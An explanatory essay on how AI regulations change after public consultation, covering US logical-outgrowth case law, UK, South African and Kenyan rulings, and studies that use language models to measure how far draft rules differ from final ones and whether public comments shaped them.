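# Keeping public comment meaningful when AI rules change after consultation

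## What is lost when a text changes after people have commented?

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence usually hold a consultation first, in which they publish a draft or a plan and invite outsiders to comment on it. The text they later adopt often differs from the one people read. Suppose an agency proposes that "a platform with more than a million users must show a permanent on-screen label on any video that AI has generated." It takes comments for thirty days, and seven months later it adopts a rule with three changes. The label need only appear for the first five seconds, because broadcasters commented that a permanent one would cover the subtitles. The rule now covers audio, because fake voice recordings of politicians began to circulate after the comment period closed. Paid advertising is exempt, because the trade ministry would not approve the rule otherwise.

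Each of these is a late change, meaning a change of substance made after the consultation has closed. Consider a platform that carries only audiobooks, many of them in synthetic voices. Its lawyer read the draft in spring, saw the word "video" and put it aside. By winter the platform has to label its catalogue. It had the same thirty days to comment as everyone else, but the draft gave it no reason to do so. Should the agency have held a second round, a further comment period on the changed text? Its officials could reply that the text changed because they listened to comments, which would be true of the change on subtitles.

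Commenting on a draft is pointless if the draft cannot change afterwards, but if it can change without limit, the final rule can be a different one from the rule people commented on. American judges have complained about both problems, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum*, a guide to the case law for officials who write rules, collects their remarks. In 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington called it an "absurdity" that an agency should be able to learn from comments only by risking another round of them. In 1980 the same court added that an agency tied to its exact draft would have to choose between ignoring every comment and "an interminable step-by-step process" of new notices. In a 2022 case about drones, the court observed that without some limit on changes, agencies could escape their duty to consult by adopting final rules unrelated to their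 proposals.

English law has the same tension. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), a dispute over a London council's tax scheme, the UK Supreme Court endorsed four conditions for a fair consultation. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a "formative stage", give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the results conscientiously into account. The first two conditions are hard to meet together, because an authority that consults very early has little text to show, and by the time it has a finished text it has usually made up its mind.

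Advocates of more consultation and people who worry about delay disagree about intermediate cases like the audio clause. Hardly anyone on either side wants a new comment period for a corrected comma or would defend a final rule on a different subject from the draft. Beyond causing delay, requiring another round of comment for every real improvement gives an agency a reason to leave a flawed draft alone.

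### Rules and bills

The audiobook platform's protection depends largely on who wrote the text. An agency makes rules under powers granted by a legislature. In the United States, most such rules go through notice and comment, which *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) describes in three steps. First, the agency publishes a proposal with its legal authority and either the terms of the rule or a description of the subjects involved. It then accepts written comments, typically for thirty days. After considering them, it issues the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

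In practice that statement includes a response to comments, which explains what the agency did with them and why. The agency must answer only significant comments, roughly those that would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted them, or that cast doubt on whether its position is reasonable. A court can set the rule aside if the agency doesn't answer them. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, points out that the governing statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, does not explicitly require a written response. Judges built the duty over decades, and in 2015 the Supreme Court described it as part of the procedure itself. Courts also developed the "logical outgrowth" test, under which a final rule has moved too far from the proposal if people could not have anticipated the change.

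Consultation is imperfect even when the text does not change afterward. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue in *Democratizing Rule Development* that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposal, when they most need outside information and are most open to alternatives. The public therefore already comments late, and changing the text after consultation takes away some of the influence it has left.

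Legislation works differently. A member or minister introduces a bill, and a committee may hold a hearing on it. Members then amend the text, sometimes several times and sometimes just before the vote. If there is a second chamber, much of this happens again there. Witnesses at the hearing comment on the bill as it stands that day, and nobody has to write to them afterwards to explain later changes.

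The legal duty to consult is usually much weaker here. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), college teachers claimed a right to take part in their employer's policy meetings. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution gives members of the public no right to be heard by bodies that make policy, and remarked that legislatures, including Congress, frequently pass bills without any hearing. The Court relied on a 1915 opinion by Justice Holmes. Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct voice in it, and their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule.

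That reasoning also explains why agencies face stricter duties. Voters can remove a legislator but not the official who drafted the labeling rule. An appeals court decision in the Department of Transportation's guide describes notice and comment as a way to restore public participation after a legislature has handed power to "unrepresentative agencies". A second reason for the judges in *Knight* was that they did not see how a court could define and enforce a right to be heard by a legislature without intruding on the other branches of government. Even outside legislatures, the common law contains no general duty to consult the people a measure may affect, as the UK Supreme Court noted in *Moseley*. The duty has to come from a statute, or from a promise, an established practice or an interest strong enough to create a legitimate expectation.

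South Africa is an exception, because its constitution obliges Parliament to facilitate public involvement in lawmaking. In *South African Iron and Steel Institute v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2023), the Constitutional Court considered a bill that amended the legal definition of "waste". The public had several chances to comment between 2015 and 2020, when the definition barely changed. In April 2020 an appeals court ruled in favor of a steelmaker that sells its slag for roads and fertilizer, finding that by-products a manufacturer intends to sell are not waste. Fourteen months later, at a committee meeting without public participation, the environment department proposed a new definition that covered anything a manufacturer had no further use for in its own processes, whether or not it had commercial value. The committee endorsed it without discussion. The steel and fertilizer industries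 found the new definition on a parliamentary monitoring website weeks later and asked for a hearing, but did not get one.

Parliament made the familiar argument that it cannot start a new comment process for every amendment. The court rejected this, noting that Parliament had invited comment while the amendments to the definition were superficial and stopped when they became material. It unanimously struck down the new definition and added that if Parliament still wanted the text, another round of comment need not take long.

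### Where late changes come from

The three edits to the labeling rule have different origins, and the origin matters to whether the agency should ask again.

On its face, the case for a second round is weakest when a change answers comments, as the five-second label did, because the subject was already open and the first round was meant to prompt such changes. The Supreme Court of Kenya took this view in *Cabinet Secretary for the National Treasury and Planning vs. Okiya Omtatah Okoiti* (2024), after a lower court had struck down 21 sections of a finance act that the National Assembly introduced after public participation. The Supreme Court held that Parliament need not consult again on amendments that carry out what the public proposed, and thought it unreasonable to require this for a time-sensitive finance bill. This seems right for most cases, though it treats "the public" as one party.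 The broadcasters asked for a shorter label, but a group that campaigns against deepfakes never saw their letter and might have wanted to respond.

New events and new technical facts are a better reason to reopen comment, because nobody could have commented on recordings that did not yet exist. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists new information and changed circumstances among the reasons an agency may want to reopen comment. Unfortunately, the event that justifies a second round is often also the reason to hurry. Fake recordings keep circulating without a label while an agency takes comments on them.

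It is harder to decide whether a political bargain calls for a second round of comment. The trade ministry's exemption rests on no new fact, and a second round may well be futile because the parties to a deal have little wish to reopen it. Such a bargain is not obviously improper in a legislature, where majorities form by bargaining and legislators answer for the result at elections. An agency has less excuse, because it is supposed to justify its rule with reasons that a court can check. The case for a second round is therefore strong where the bargain replaces reasons the public was entitled to see, and weak if the only aim is to give the drafter better information.

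In real cases these origins mix, and drafters have some freedom in how they describe them. The South African department presented its new definition when a provincial delegation asked for a simpler one, so formally it was answering a request. It was also reacting to the appeals court's new ruling, which by its own account it wanted in part to counteract. The new definition was not simpler, and in the judges' words it "radically expanded" the scope of the law.

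### What consultation is for

To say what a late change costs, one needs to know what the first round was supposed to provide. The lists vary. A 1983 American decision names better rules through exposure to diverse comment, fairness to the parties whom a rule affects, and a record of evidence for judges to review. The judgment in *Moseley* speaks of better decisions, of avoiding a sense of injustice, and of the democratic principle. Corcoran counts four functions: accuracy, accountability through the courts, democratic legitimacy, and a "right to be taken seriously". With a little forcing, these come down to three purposes: information for the drafter, fair warning to those who will have to live with the rule, and public accountability for the choice. (The right to be taken seriously straddles the last two.)

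A late change can damage one of these without affecting the others. With the five-second label, for example, platforms knew that the label's design was under discussion, and the agency publicly explained why it shortened the display time. But no commenter had any reason to tell the agency whether viewers notice a label that vanishes after five seconds, so the agency lacked that information and the number is a guess.

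In the audio example, the main loss is warning. Even if the agency's engineers already knew all they needed to about synthetic voices and its published reasons are excellent, the audiobook platform had no chance to object or to budget for the work. The length of an edit is a poor guide to this kind of harm. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2018) concerns a dispute over one word, "veterinarian", which the National Assembly added to a medicines bill without involving the public in that change. The addition brought an entire profession under a licensing requirement.

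Advertisers gain from the advertising exemption, so they need no warning of it, and the agency may have plenty of evidence on advertising. But if the agency's statement of reasons leaves out the ministry, readers cannot tell who asked for the exemption or why. Levin explains that giving reasons lets people evaluate an agency's justification and treats those who lose by a rule as entitled to an explanation. Publishing the reason for the exemption would fix this, but a second round of comments alone would not, since the agency could take comments for another thirty days and still not mention the ministry. Legislatures seldom have to publish their reasons. The Supreme Court of Kenya found no express duty on Parliament to give reasons for accepting or rejecting the public's views, though it recommended that Parliament make every version of a bill accessible.

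Some late changes do all three kinds of damage. The steel and fertilizer producers estimated that a waste licence would cost about 500,000 rand and that compliance could take at least a year, but the bill gave them 60 days to apply. Parliament did not invite that evidence, the producers had no notice before the committee acted, and the committee held no debate that anyone could later use to hold it to account.

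### Why AI sharpens the problem

None of this is unique to AI, but AI makes changes prompted by new events and facts much more common. Someone drafting rules on bridges can assume that bridges will be much the same when the comment period ends, whereas AI models and the harms people do with them change within months. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, argue that the traditional call for comment no longer works well partly because the technology changed quickly and policymakers could not keep pace.

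Short statutory deadlines make the problem worse. Suppose the legislature gave the labeling agency twelve months. It spends four on the draft and one on comments, which leaves seven to read them, answer them and finish the text. The fake recordings appear in month nine. A thirty-day second round would end in month ten at the earliest, with less than two months left for the new comments. The agency can adopt the audio clause without taking comments on it, leave audio for a separate rule, or miss its deadline. Agencies under such pressure have sometimes skipped comment altogether. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a U.S. Court of Appeals reviewed a clean-air rule that the federal agency had issued without prior notice or comment because its head believed a tight statutory schedule gave him "good cause" to skip them.

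First rounds of consultation on AI have also drawn few comments. Aaronson and Moreno compared three. Australia's, on a discussion paper about responsible AI, drew 510 submissions. An American one, on AI models whose inner parameters anyone can download, drew 326. Colombia's, on a roadmap for ethical AI, drew 73, more than half of them from academics. None of these consultations was on a finished draft rule, so they are not evidence about late changes themselves. They do suggest that an agency may have few comments to draw on when it must suddenly write a clause on something new.

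Rapid change in the technology is a reason to hold more rounds of comment, but also a reason to limit them, because the technology keeps changing during each round. An agency that reopens comment in month nine to ask about recorded voices may find in month eleven that the complaints are now about live calls.

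## How much do rules change after comment, and do comments cause it?

The audiobook platform's lawyer read a draft rule about video, but the final rule also covered audio. Until recently, nobody could say how often rules change like this, because finding out meant comparing each draft with its final version line by line. Language models have made that comparison much easier. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 US federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. They used models to trace what happened to each instruction in the drafts.

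Of the 42.3 million comments, 30.6 million went to the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, including about 25 million in a single 2017 dispute over net neutrality. The team has so far used that agency's comments only to test its method. Its findings about what commenters achieve are based on only the other 11.7 million or so, of which about 8.3 million contained text that software could read.

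### Turning rules into something countable

The unit of counting is the provision, which is a single obligation, permission, prohibition, condition or exception. For example, a 2023 proposal on gray triggerfish in the Gulf of Mexico contains three: commercial boats may land 25 fish per trip, the limit applies until the fleet reaches its quota, and another paragraph governs what happens after that. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini extracted about 676,000 provisions from the proposed and final rules. Software grouped near-identical comment letters, so a campaign that sent 98,000 copies of one letter about national monuments counts once. Meta's Llama 3.3 then split the comments into 13.6 million separate claims and the agencies' published answers into about 95,000 responses.

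Comparing every claim with every provision would have taken too many model calls, so the team narrowed the candidates in stages. A fast program converted each text into a list of numbers and selected pairs with similar numbers. A slower program scored the two texts of each pair together, and gpt-5-mini then gave a yes or no on the pairs that scored high enough. At first, gpt-5-mini's answers agreed with a set of reference links from the net neutrality case only 67 percent of the time, because it treated an agency's rejection of a comment as a failure to address it. Agreement rose to 96 percent after the instructions were clarified to say that rejecting a comment counts as addressing it.

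To compare each draft rule with the final rule, gpt-5-mini received two numbered lists of provisions and labeled every item as same, modified, removed or added. A larger model then looked for pairs that gpt-5-mini had missed or matched wrongly. This worked for 6,954 dockets (a docket is an agency's file on one rulemaking) that had provisions in both the draft and the final rule. Agencies kept 80,246 provisions as they were, modified 12,466, dropped 70,279 and added 71,857.

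Of the 162,991 provisions in the proposals, 92,712 (80,246 + 12,466), or 57 percent, survived in some form, and the other 70,279 did not. The final rules held 164,569 provisions, of which 71,857, or 44 percent, have no match in the proposals. In the labeling example, the cut to five seconds would count as a modified provision and the exemption for paid advertising as an added one.

### How much of the 44 percent is real?

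There are good reasons to think that 44 percent is too high an estimate of the share of final provisions that are new. If it were accurate, the public would have seen little more than half of the final provisions in draft.

If the model misses an obligation in the draft but extracts it from the final rule, the obligation looks new. This is a real risk because the first extraction returned no provisions for about 23,000 documents, which the team had to repair in two further passes. Matches are also one to one, so if an agency splits a long obligation into two short ones, at least one half has nothing to match. Agencies also renumber sections and move paragraphs, and the team's instructions to the reviewing model warn that the matching commonly misses such cases. Each missed match counts twice, once as a dropped provision and once as an added one. The reviewing model proposed 1,966 mergers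 to correct such misses, but the team had instructed it to propose one only when highly confident, so more misses probably remain.

Even without errors, the extraction would also miss the preamble, the explanatory text in which an agency describes alternatives and asks questions. If an agency asked there whether to exempt small firms and then exempted them, the exemption would appear as an added provision even though readers of the notice had fair warning.

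Some mistakes run the other way. The model had instructions to prefer "modified" when it was unsure, and a later check found 2,468 "modified" pairs that really concerned different obligations. Moving those to the added column would raise the 44 percent by about a point and a half. The human check of this step is thin: one annotator, who could see the model's answer, looked at ten pairs and agreed with all ten. (The main text of *DOCKET* speaks of 50 hand-checked labels for each of eleven steps, but the appendix that tabulates the results shows ten or fewer.)

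Two other studies also count changes in obligations, but use different methods. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules with a program that looks for similar wording and grammar. About 13,700 proposed obligations disappeared, about 2,050 were modified, and about 6,700 obligations in the final rules had no counterpart in the proposals. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 29 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and matched obligations using a score for similarity of meaning. Of the 12,243 obligations in the proposals, they found that only 210 were dropped, while the final rules added 487.

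| Study | Material | Proposed provisions unchanged | Proposed provisions dropped | Final provisions with no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets, many agencies | 49% | 43% | 44% |
| Leahey | 954 pairs of rules | about 22–32% | about 59–68% | about 41–51% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings | 48% | 2% | 4% |

(Leahey's figures are ranges because they depend on whether his 32 percent survival rate includes the modified obligations. Most of the percentages in the table follow from the studies' raw counts.)

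Differences between agencies probably explain little of the large gap between 4 and 44 percent, since the EPA alone accounts for more than 5,000 of the dockets in the larger corpus. The likelier cause is the threshold for a match. Fan and Yao count a proposed obligation as revised rather than dropped whenever something in the final rule scores at least 0.55 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Duties to report two different pollutants in the same rulemaking might well score that high. Leahey acknowledges that his program errs in the opposite direction, because it can miss an idea that the agency kept but thoroughly reworded. The agreement between his results and the DOCKET figures is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Spangher and colleagues took their extraction prompts from his work.

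Only the column for unchanged provisions seems somewhat reliable, because two teams with very different matching rules both found that a little under half of what agencies propose survives intact. It is still unclear whether agencies mostly revised or mostly replaced the rest. The difference matters to the audiobook platform because someone reading the draft can anticipate a revised clause far more easily than a new one.

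### Whose words are they?

Rules can change after a comment period for reasons other than the comments. To look for signs of the commenters' influence, Spangher and colleagues sampled 1,000 cases in which a claim from a comment matched a modified or added provision of a final rule. They used gpt-5-mini to classify whether the agency had adopted the commenter's phrasing, met the point in its own words, only dealt with the same topic, or rejected the suggestion.

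For the 800 cases with a modified provision, the model found the commenter's phrasing in 10.8 percent and a response in the agency's own words in another 11.8 percent. For the 200 cases with an added provision, the shares were 26 and 32 percent. Sampling error alone is about plus or minus six points on the 26 percent figure. A human annotator reviewed 70 shuffled cases without seeing the model's labels. The annotator confirmed 80 percent of the 51 cases that the model had labeled direct uptake, or 86 percent counting close paraphrases, but also found shared language in most of the 19 that the model had labeled otherwise. The rates are therefore approximate, because the model missed some borrowings and reported others that weren't there.

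These are also percentages of matched pairs of comments and provisions, so they do not mean that a quarter of new provisions came from the public. Provisions that drew more comments had more chances to enter the sample, and those that drew none could not enter it.

Even a confirmed match between the wording of a comment and a final rule doesn't show that the comment caused the change. One of the strongest candidates for uptake in *DOCKET* concerns restricted airspace called R-2511. The proposal allowed its use on weekdays with seven days' notice. A commenter argued that a temporary flight restriction would be better because the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule created the restricted area and capped its use at 36 days a year. The case counts as direct uptake because the number appears in the comment and not in the draft. But the commenter seems to have been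 describing the plan, presumably from information already in circulation, and wanted a temporary flight restriction instead. In another case on the same list, the comment and the final rule both refer to the same section of a manufacturer's service bulletin, which the agency could have read for itself.

In other cases, the evidence that comments caused the change is stronger. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter replied that the useful message is that a wheelchair is *not* on the aircraft. The final rule requires airlines to tell passengers, before the cabin door closes, whether their wheelchair is aboard and whether it was too big or heavy to fit. The comment seems to have helped, though another airline, a disability group or a member of staff might have made the same point in a meeting.

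The best general evidence that comments influence rules comes from comparing the rules' text with the agencies' own explanations. A comment's wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time when the agency said it agreed with the comment, and 2.6 percent of the time when it said it disagreed. Agencies write those explanations with judges in mind, so the explanations are not neutral, but coincidence would not produce such a large gap. Some comments do change rules, and agencies' statements about which ones they accepted are informative.

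Looking for shared wording also misses much of the influence comments have. When a comment persuades an agency to delete a provision, the deletion adds no wording to the rule that could be matched to the comment, and agencies dropped more than five times as many provisions as they modified.

### Do agencies listen mainly to business?

Researchers debated this long before language models arrived, but they read rules and comments by hand, which limited most studies to tens or hundreds of rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, place Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) among the early studies that found little evidence of disproportionate business influence. But Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters have the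 greatest effect. This work includes her *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006) and Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). The latter reported that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not.

Fan and Yao object to measuring whether a rule as a whole moved toward one side. A long rule may contain hundreds of obligations, and a single overall judgment cannot separate changes made in response to comments from changes the agency decided on independently. When they looked at individual obligations, the direction of the comments made no clear difference. Agencies revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those that had at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. If agencies simply yielded to pressure, opposition should have a clearer effect on which obligations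 they revised. The test is rough because an obligation with both opponents and supporters counts in both groups.

Their data cannot settle the dispute over business influence. Among heavily discussed obligations, organizations made up most of the commenters on 87 percent of those that received only editorial changes, and on 57 percent of those that changed in substance. This suggests organizations were not getting their way, but the editorial group contained just 15 obligations, "organizations" includes charities as well as companies, and the researchers had to guess from comment titles which commenters were organizations. Under a stricter way of guessing, only four of 111 obligations had an organizational majority.

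The largest recent study, Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues report it, the binding text did not change in roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so to build a record that would hold up in court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin 2025) describes organized interests also preparing for lawsuits, by sending massive comments that seem designed for "packing the record." Counting citations will therefore overstate how much comments influence rules. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) finds, encouragingly, that the Securities and Exchange Commission responded more to good comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members, but it measures response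 by whether the final rule cited the comment, so it may overstate influence too.

The findings of *Hearing, Not Heeding* and *DOCKET* are more alike than their wording suggests, although Spangher and colleagues call agencies "broadly responsive" in the latter. In *DOCKET*, agencies accepted 25 percent of the comments they answered and partly accepted another 11 percent. They stated no concession in response to the rest, a little under two-thirds. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of rules with a large economic impact, found changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a change of substance succeeded much less often. A commenter who gets an answer therefore has roughly a one in three chance of getting at least part of the request, and better odds when the request is small.

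The main disagreement is about who benefits. It is hard to settle partly because all these studies measure only changes made after the draft appears. Holm and Goodwin cite research that finds organized commenters influential before the formal comment stage as well as during it. A company that has already shaped the draft has no reason to ask for changes, so a study of changes will record it as having had no influence.

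### The AI consultations

The rules in these studies concern aircraft, fish, wheelchairs and Medicare. Spangher and colleagues break their results down by agency, not by subject, so they give no separate rate of change for rules on AI. The evidence on AI consists of a description of a few consultations and a study of the comments submitted.

Aaronson and Moreno also examined what Australia, Colombia and the United States did with the comments they received. Colombia's science ministry released a draft roadmap for ethical AI two days before it opened the consultation on January 29, 2024. It did not attach the draft to the consultation announcement, and at least one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The consultation closed on February 6, and the final roadmap came out six days later. The final version said that citizens' contributions had improved the text, but it kept the draft's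 structure and content and did not identify any change prompted by a comment. When the researchers asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analyzed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones.

The ministry could have read 73 responses in six days, so speed alone does not prove that it ignored them, but nobody outside can check. Colombia's case is also the reverse of the audiobook platform's. If the final text matches the draft, people had fair warning of everything in it, and a second round would have added little. The problem was that the first round had little prospect of changing anything.

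The American consultation ran from February 20 to March 27, 2024. In its July report, the agency said it had sought comment but did not show how the comments had affected its conclusions. Australia did considerably more. The government took submissions from June 1 to August 4, 2023, and held roundtables and a town hall. In January 2024 it published an interim response that set out what people had said and what it proposed to do about it. Some submissions had called for specialized oversight, and the government responded with a temporary expert group on AI guardrails.

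Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, since their own account links a new advisory body to requests in the submissions. Their evidence shows that Colombia and the United States failed to explain how they used comments, but it can't show that officials ignored them, since officials may have adopted suggestions without saying so. The American and Australian consultations also had no draft text against which to measure changes.

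Tran and colleagues analyzed 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, which included proposed rules and requests for information. They excluded duplicates and comments shorter than two pages. That cut removed 10,452 comments, about 80 percent of them from individuals, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary people. At equal length, comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses cited mostly websites. These results are surprising given the common worry that AI companies will bury regulators in technical material. About 42 percent of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment arrived.

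This weakens the concern that companies dominate the comment file with evidence, but it doesn't address other routes of industry influence, such as lobbying. Citing a source is only one way to inform an agency, and a company that describes how its own system works may give officials information that no university could. Most importantly, Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence influenced a regulator, because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation.

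### Changes that no comment asked for

Studies that start from comments cannot find changes that nobody requested. Fan and Yao started from the 12,243 proposed obligations and matched comments to only 684 of them, or 5.6 percent, while the agency revised about 6,300. Even if all 684 were revised, roughly nine in ten of the revised obligations would have had no comment matched to them.

That figure is probably too high. More than half of the comments the EPA receives consist only of an attached file, and the study recovered text from only a sample of those files. Companies and campaign groups tend to put their detailed requests in these attachments. The matching also ignored any comment whose wording differed too much from the obligation's. A commenter who says the agency's cost estimate is wrong may cause thirty revisions without mentioning any of them.

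The DOCKET counts support a lower but firmer floor for the share of changed provisions that drew no comment. Commenters addressed about 63,000 of the 302,000 proposed provisions in the whole corpus, roughly a fifth. In the 6,954 dockets with both a draft and a final version, agencies modified or dropped 82,745 provisions. Even if every provision with a comment had been in those dockets and had changed, nearly 20,000 of the changed provisions, about a quarter, would have drawn no comment. The true share is likely to be well above that, because agencies presumably left some provisions unchanged after people commented on them. Errors in matching affect this estimate too.

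Many changes, quite possibly most, fall on provisions that no comment directly addressed. Researchers largely have to infer why agencies make them. Fan and Yao suggest review by the White House budget office, technical reconsideration inside the agency, statutory deadlines and the threat of litigation, but their data do not show how many changes each cause produced. The counts also do not separate major changes from trivial ones. A new cross-reference counts as much as a new class of regulated companies, and when a model re-read part of DOCKET's "modified" group, it classed 3,485 pairs as purely cosmetic.

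None of these studies compares rules that went through a second round of comment with similar rules that did not, so they do not show whether another round would have improved the text. They cover US federal agencies, not legislatures. They also do not show how many people, like the audiobook platform, faced a new duty but had no earlier reason to comment. The existing DOCKET data should allow a start on that last question. It contains 71,857 added provisions and 494,487 links between commenters' claims and the provisions of final rules, but Spangher and colleagues do not report how many of the added provisions have no link.

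## When does US law require a second round of comment?

If the labeling agency were part of the US federal government and the audiobook platform sued it, the case would depend on section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. According to the text in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, a notice may leave out the terms of the proposed rule and give only "a description of the subjects and issues involved". The section does not mention a second round of comment or contain the phrase "logical outgrowth".

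Courts derive a limit on late changes from the duty to give notice. If an agency proposed a rule on video labels and then adopted one on fishing quotas, the public would have had a comment period but no notice of the rule adopted. The duty must therefore limit how much the final rule can differ from the proposal. Section 553 doesn't define that limit, so courts have had to set it.

### From Boston's parking spaces to the Supreme Court

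The phrase "logical outgrowth" comes from *South Terminal Corp. v. EPA* (1974), a First Circuit case about a plan to cut exhaust fumes in Boston. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the plan in July 1973, held two days of hearings and took written comments until August 1. In November it published a changed plan that froze or cut parking and set aside lanes for buses and car pools. Parking companies, oil companies and Sears, Roebuck sued. Several of them complained that the final plan differed so radically from the proposal that they had no meaningful forewarning of it. The court rejected the complaint. It held that even substantial changes were lawful if they were "in character with the original scheme" and a logical outgrowth of the notice and comments already given.

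Five years later the same court had to apply this to pesticide rules. The EPA had sorted organic pesticides into three groups with different pollution limits. The rules took effect immediately but were open to comment. Almost all the companies that commented criticized the groups as incoherent, and they wanted more groups. The EPA agreed with the criticism but merged all three groups into one.

The companies said that the change took them entirely by surprise. Chief Judge Coffin (1979) reasoned in *BASF Wyandotte Corp. v. Costle* that people who persuade an agency to give up a scheme should expect it to adopt another, which need not be the one they asked for. One of the companies, Monsanto, evidently knew that the agency might not keep its original approach, because its comments discussed what should happen "if the Agency intends to pursue the subcategorization approach". For Coffin, the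 essential question was whether the first round had given commenters a fair chance to address what ended up in the final rule. He restated this as whether a new round would be their "first occasion to offer new and different criticisms" that the agency might find convincing.

Another of the companies, Eli Lilly, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and the Court declined in *Eli Lilly and Co. v. Costle* (1980). Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Powell, dissented. He called the lower court's conclusion "carefully reasoned" and was not ready to disagree with it. But he thought the Court should decide when an agency must republish a rule it has changed very substantially in response to comments, because he expected the question to become more important.

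The Supreme Court did not take up the question until 2007. Evelyn Coke had cared for people in their homes for over twenty years, employed by a company that paid her no overtime. As Posivak recounts in *More on Today's Opinion in Long Island Care at Home v. Coke*, a 1975 Labor Department regulation exempted such workers from federal wage law, and a unanimous Court upheld it. Coke argued, among other things, that the department had given inadequate notice, because it first proposed to keep the law's protection for workers employed by many of the larger companies and then exempted them all. Justice Breyer answered that the proposal meant only that the department was considering the idea and might adopt or withdraw it. The Court saw no reason why withdrawal was not "reasonably foreseeable".

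Breyer described logical outgrowth as the appeals courts' usual reading of the statute and said its aim was "fair notice". He did not say how to measure foreseeability, and the Supreme Court has not set out a detailed test since. The detailed law still comes from the appeals courts, especially the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal rules.

### What the notice put in play

Judges start with the notice and ask what a sensible reader would have thought was open to change. The broad subject of the rule does not settle this, as *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985) illustrates. The Department of Agriculture was revising the list of foods available through a nutrition program for mothers and young children. Its notice discussed sugar in some detail, but only in products such as cereal and juice, and proposed keeping flavored milk on the list. The department removed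 flavored milk after 78 commenters asked it to.

The chocolate makers had not commented, and the appeals court thought they had no reason to. The program had long allowed flavored milk, and the department's notice expressed concern about sugar in other foods without mentioning milk, which suggested that flavored milk would still be allowed. The court ordered the department to reopen the comment period. The audiobook platform is in much the same position, because the draft its lawyer read named only video.

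The seventy-eight letters did not help the department, even though anyone who read them would have known that people objected to flavored milk. The Washington court took the same view in a case about hazardous waste. The EPA had proposed to make companies test their waste for dangerous properties such as toxicity, and to list some other wastes by name. In the final rules it added that any mixture of a listed waste with other solid waste would count as hazardous until someone proved otherwise. The EPA admitted that the proposal contained no direct counterpart to this "mixture rule", but argued that companies must have expected it, because otherwise they could escape the rules by mixing hazardous waste with harmless waste. Some comments did seem to anticipate the rule.

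According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Shell Oil Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1992), the court held that comments from the public would not have been adequate notice even if people had widely expected the rule. It was the EPA's job to close the loophole in its proposal. This also makes practical sense. If other people's letters counted as notice, the audiobook platform's lawyer would have to read all of them to find out what the agency might do, and comments that arrived on the last day would give notice of things nobody could respond to.

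The Washington court generally measures a final rule against the agency's own proposal. This is stricter than the original formula in *South Terminal* and *BASF*, which allowed a final rule to grow out of the notice and the comments together. The court has sometimes been more lenient. Judge Rogers (2005), in *United Mine Workers of America v. Mine Safety and Health Administration*, describes an earlier case in which a commenter suggested an approach like the one the EPA eventually took. The EPA announced the approach two weeks before it issued the rule and gave people a chance to object. The court accepted this but admitted that it stretched the doctrine "to its limits".

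A rule may need a second round of comment even if every element of it appeared somewhere in the proposal. The Environmental Law Reporter (1994) summarizes a case in which the court vacated (cancelled) an emissions standard whose parts the EPA had proposed only separately. Nobody could have anticipated the combination.

### Did the agency ask?

An agency can guard against a claim that its final rule came as a surprise by asking for comment on alternatives in its proposal. In the 2022 drone case, as described in the U.S. Department of Transportation's guide, the aviation regulator proposed that drone control stations report their altitude by air pressure, and asked whether they should also report a satellite measurement. The final rule required only the satellite measurement. A drone user sued, arguing that the notice had not indicated that satellite measurement might be the only method. The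 court found that the change was not a surprise, because the request for comment on both methods had given him a chance to address the accuracy of satellite measurements, and other commenters had done so.

A more troubling example concerns the refuge chambers where coal miners shelter after an accident. The mine safety agency proposed 60 cubic feet of space per miner. It recognized that this would be difficult in mines with low roofs, where chambers might have to be longer or wider. The final rule instead allowed chambers in the lowest mines to provide as little as 30 cubic feet per miner. The miners' union said it never had a chance to comment on "coffin-sized spaces".

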